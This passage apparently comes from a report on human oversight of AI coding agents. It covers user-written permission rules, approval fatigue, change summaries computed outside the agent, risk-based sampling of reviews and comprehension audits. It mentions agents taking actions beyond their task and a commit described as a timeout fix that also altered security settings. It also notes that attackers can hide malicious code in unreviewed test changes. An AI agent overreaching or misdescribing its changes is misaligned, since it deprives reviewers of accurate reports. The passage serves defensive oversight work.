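Letting users write their own rules has had disappointing results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with people who were not professional programmers. According to Salerno and colleagues, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Their rules blocked fewer actions beyond the assigned task than either reviewing each action or letting a model decide. Most participants set most of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

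### Summaries from outside the agent

A pipeline can give reviewers facts that do not come from the agent. Ordinary code can list the files a change touches, new dependencies, altered permissions and the sites the job contacted. It can take these from the change and the runner's records, provided the agent cannot edit those records. In the certificate example, if somebody had written a rule for security settings, the list would at least have shown that a commit described as a timeout fix also touched those settings in the download code.

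A model could explain these facts in plain language, but it would have to work without the agent's account or the outsider's text. Fully excluding such text is difficult when the change itself contains text, as NVIDIA's test showed. Reviewers should therefore see the computed list beside any explanation, so that they can notice what the explanation leaves out.

### Choosing which changes to read

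He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. Some open-source projects already seem to base this choice on risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that projects that merged agents' pull requests without review did so for 69% of changes to tests, 41% of code reorganisations and 25% of bug fixes.

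These priorities make sense for accidental mistakes, but an attacker can hide malicious code in the kind of change that reviewers skip. Test code runs on the pipeline's machines, so a malicious test can do damage there even though it never ships to users. A team that doesn't review every low-risk change should therefore read a random sample of them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a more demanding kind of sampling for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would select a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI assistance. If nobody could explain a key part, development that depended on the work would stop until somebody could. The audits would test whether approvals reflect understanding, which a count of approvals cannot show. They would take skilled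 people's time, and they suit an organisation with employees better than a project run by volunteers.

Sampling is better at exposing a repeated problem than at catching a single attack. If a team reads a random 10% of its low-risk changes, it has about a 65% chance of reading at least one of ten bad ones, but if an attacker needs only one bad change, the team has only a 10% chance of reading it. A person has to read every change that can alter a workflow, a credential's permissions or a release.
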